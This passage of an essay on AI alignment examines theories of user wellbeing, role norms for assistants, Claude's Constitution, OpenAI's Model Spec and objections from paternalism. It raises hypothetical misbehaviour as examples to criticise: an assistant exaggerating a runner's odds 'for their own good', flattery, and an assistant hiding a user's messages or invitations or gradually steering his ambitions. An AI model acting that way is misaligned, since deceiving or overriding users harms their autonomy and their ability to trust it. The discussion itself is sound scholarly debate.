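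Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The method may therefore identify expertise that comes from experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though this result covers only one value and one topic.

The graph resembles coherent extrapolated volition, but it moves in small steps that living people can check. Its weak point is the stories, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Some people may have approved of a well-told story rather than the change itself. The study also does not show that a system trained on the graph would give better advice, because the researchers had not yet trained one.

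### Wishes, roles and flourishing

Even a perfect model of someone's values leaves open what a system should do with it. The smallest change would be to serve informed preferences instead of expressed ones, for example by giving Fred the box that contains the diamond. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers this a partial solution for people who are learning about the world or their own tastes. Serving informed preferences doesn't help when someone's values change and not just their knowledge, as happened to the man who was reluctant to adopt and then came to love the child.

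The paper proposes that a system should follow the norms of its role. An accountant can do a client's books well without a view on what makes the client's life go well. For a general-purpose system, the paper suggests the role of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it doesn't know everything a person wants, and would not pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It would sometimes put people's values before their immediate requests, let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

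Following standards set for an assistant's role avoids the need to choose a theory of wellbeing for most everyday work. But accountants have professional standards that took generations to develop, and AI assistants don't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, which would not be easy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people want strict limits on what an AI system will say, while others object to such limits or call them censorship. An assistant's role also includes helping people, and if it puts a user's values before the user's request, it needs some idea of what would help.

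Laukkonen and colleagues propose a more ambitious aim, that AI systems should support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare current safety research to psychology when it studied mainly illness. Flourishing, for them, includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, and may differ between cultures and individuals. This resembles an objective list, though they insist that people should decide for themselves what flourishing means in their own lives. They also suggest that a system with a positive aim would be less likely to flatter people, so developers would not have to correct each fault separately. That is plausible, but the paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test the idea.

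In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a narrower aim, which is to make a system as competent as possible at solving a user's problem, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They judge competence by results, so a business plan is good if the business survives, not if the user likes reading it. They reject aggregated preferences as a target, but their proposal still relies heavily on preferences. The user's goal determines which results count, and they defend the limits as what people want from AI when they think about it carefully.

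Kazeev and Phan also warn that judging systems by results can favour deception. Suppose runners finish a marathon 60% of the time when an assistant honestly estimates their chances, and 70% when it exaggerates them. An assistant that treats honesty as one benefit among others will lie whenever it gives more weight to the extra ten percentage points. Unlike flattery, which aims to win people's approval, this lie would be for their own good. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The assistant could still do a good deal to steer someone without lying, by choosing what to emphasise and when to mention it. This proposal has not been tested either.

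### What developers tell their systems

Companies already have to give their assistants some guidance on these matters. Anthropic trains Claude with a long statement of how it should behave, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), whose main authors are Askell and Carlsmith. It asks Claude to consider several things about a user, and they resemble different theories of wellbeing:

| What the document asks Claude to consider | Nearest theory |
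|---|---|
| What users are asking for now, and the goals behind it | Preference satisfaction |
| Whether they would endorse relying on Claude "on reflection" | Informed preference satisfaction |
| Whether they leave a conversation feeling better off | Hedonism, or a theory based on satisfaction with life |
| Whether Claude is honest, encourages real connection and supports their growth | Objective list |
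| Their right to make risky choices about their own lives | None, since this limits what others may do to them |

The document doesn't choose between these theories. It asks Claude to draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone, without imposing its own idea of what is good for each person. That is sensible for everyday use, because the theories mostly agree that flattery and isolation are bad for people, but they disagree about harder cases. Suppose a man talks to Claude every evening for emotional support, enjoys it and would endorse it on reflection, but sees his friends less. The document says Claude can support him while showing that it cares about him having other good sources of support. This goes beyond what he asked for and is closest to an objective-list theory. If he wants to put his savings into a risky business, however, Claude may express concern but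 should respect his decision.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always behave as the document describes. The study of disempowering conversations with Claude used data from December 2025, before Anthropic published this version of the document, so it can't show whether the new version affects such conversations.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, models should help users "make their own best decisions". They should try to understand users' goals, clarify their assumptions and offer criticism when appropriate, but not steer them with an agenda. OpenAI's later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom among the Spec's purposes. Clarifying assumptions fits an informed preference theory. But the emphasis is on letting users decide, and someone could accept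 that while holding any theory of wellbeing.

### The objection from paternalism

A system that serves anything besides people's expressed wishes can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides their wishes for their own good, even if it models them well. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that clarifies that someone asking about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. She can correct the assistant if it asks her, but if it acts without asking, it treats her as someone who doesn't know her own mind. It may also be wrong, since she may want a long life, however frail, so that she can see her grandchildren grow up. If she protests, the system could dismiss the protest as another passing preference, and then nothing she said could show that it was mistaken.

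The company that builds the system will probably also have to decide what counts as good for her. Philosophers who have spent their careers on the question still disagree. A friend with a mistaken theory of wellbeing affects only a few people, but a popular assistant could mislead a large part of humanity in the same way, since more than a billion people use AI systems each month, as Laukkonen and colleagues note. And if the company earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer, it will find it easy to believe that the conversations are good for them.

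If designers made systems obey users, they would still have to choose between Alice's request to keep her away from unhealthy food and her later order for a burger. But users could at least see an obedient system's mistakes and give it new instructions.

Laukkonen and colleagues favour consent as a reply, since an assistant imposes nothing on users who have asked for its guidance. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many people already distinguish between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request, so designers could make firmer guidance optional. But people change their minds, and consent also works less well when the permission is vague. Someone who ticks a box marked "help me flourish" has not agreed to have an assistant hide messages from a friend it considers a bad influence. The company also still chooses the default for everyone who never opens the settings.

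A second reply is to let systems override people only when those people can easily undo the result. An assistant might hide a gambling app, since its user can restore it in a minute, but never cancel a wedding. This limits the damage from a mistaken theory. It doesn't cover gradual influence, because a man whose assistant has slowly talked him out of his ambitions may not want them back. It also doesn't cover lost time. If the assistant hides invitations for a year, he can unhide them but can't attend the parties he missed.

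A third answer is to advise without overriding. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Anthropic's document says Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way. This is the best of the answers for choices that mainly affect the person making them, because it lets people benefit from the system's knowledge and still reject its theory of what is good for them. But advice comes close to control when the adviser is very persuasive and supplies most of the facts. Advice also does little for people who already agree with it, such as a man who knows he should stop gambling and may want something that stops him.

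Finally, designers could count autonomy as part of wellbeing, as some objective list theorists do. A system would then have a reason not to interfere with people's choices, but other benefits could outweigh it. If the system predicts with enough confidence that a diet will add ten years to someone's life, it may rank that benefit above the loss of autonomy. To protect people's choices reliably, designers would have to treat autonomy as Kazeev and Phan treat honesty, as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. That is a moral claim about how to treat people, and designers can accept it whatever they think wellbeing is, as the argument from preference autonomy showed. They would still have to say which choices the limit protects. Anthropic's document restricts it to decisions within a person's "own life and purview", but this doesn't settle cases such as a father betting the family's savings,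 because he is also deciding for his children.
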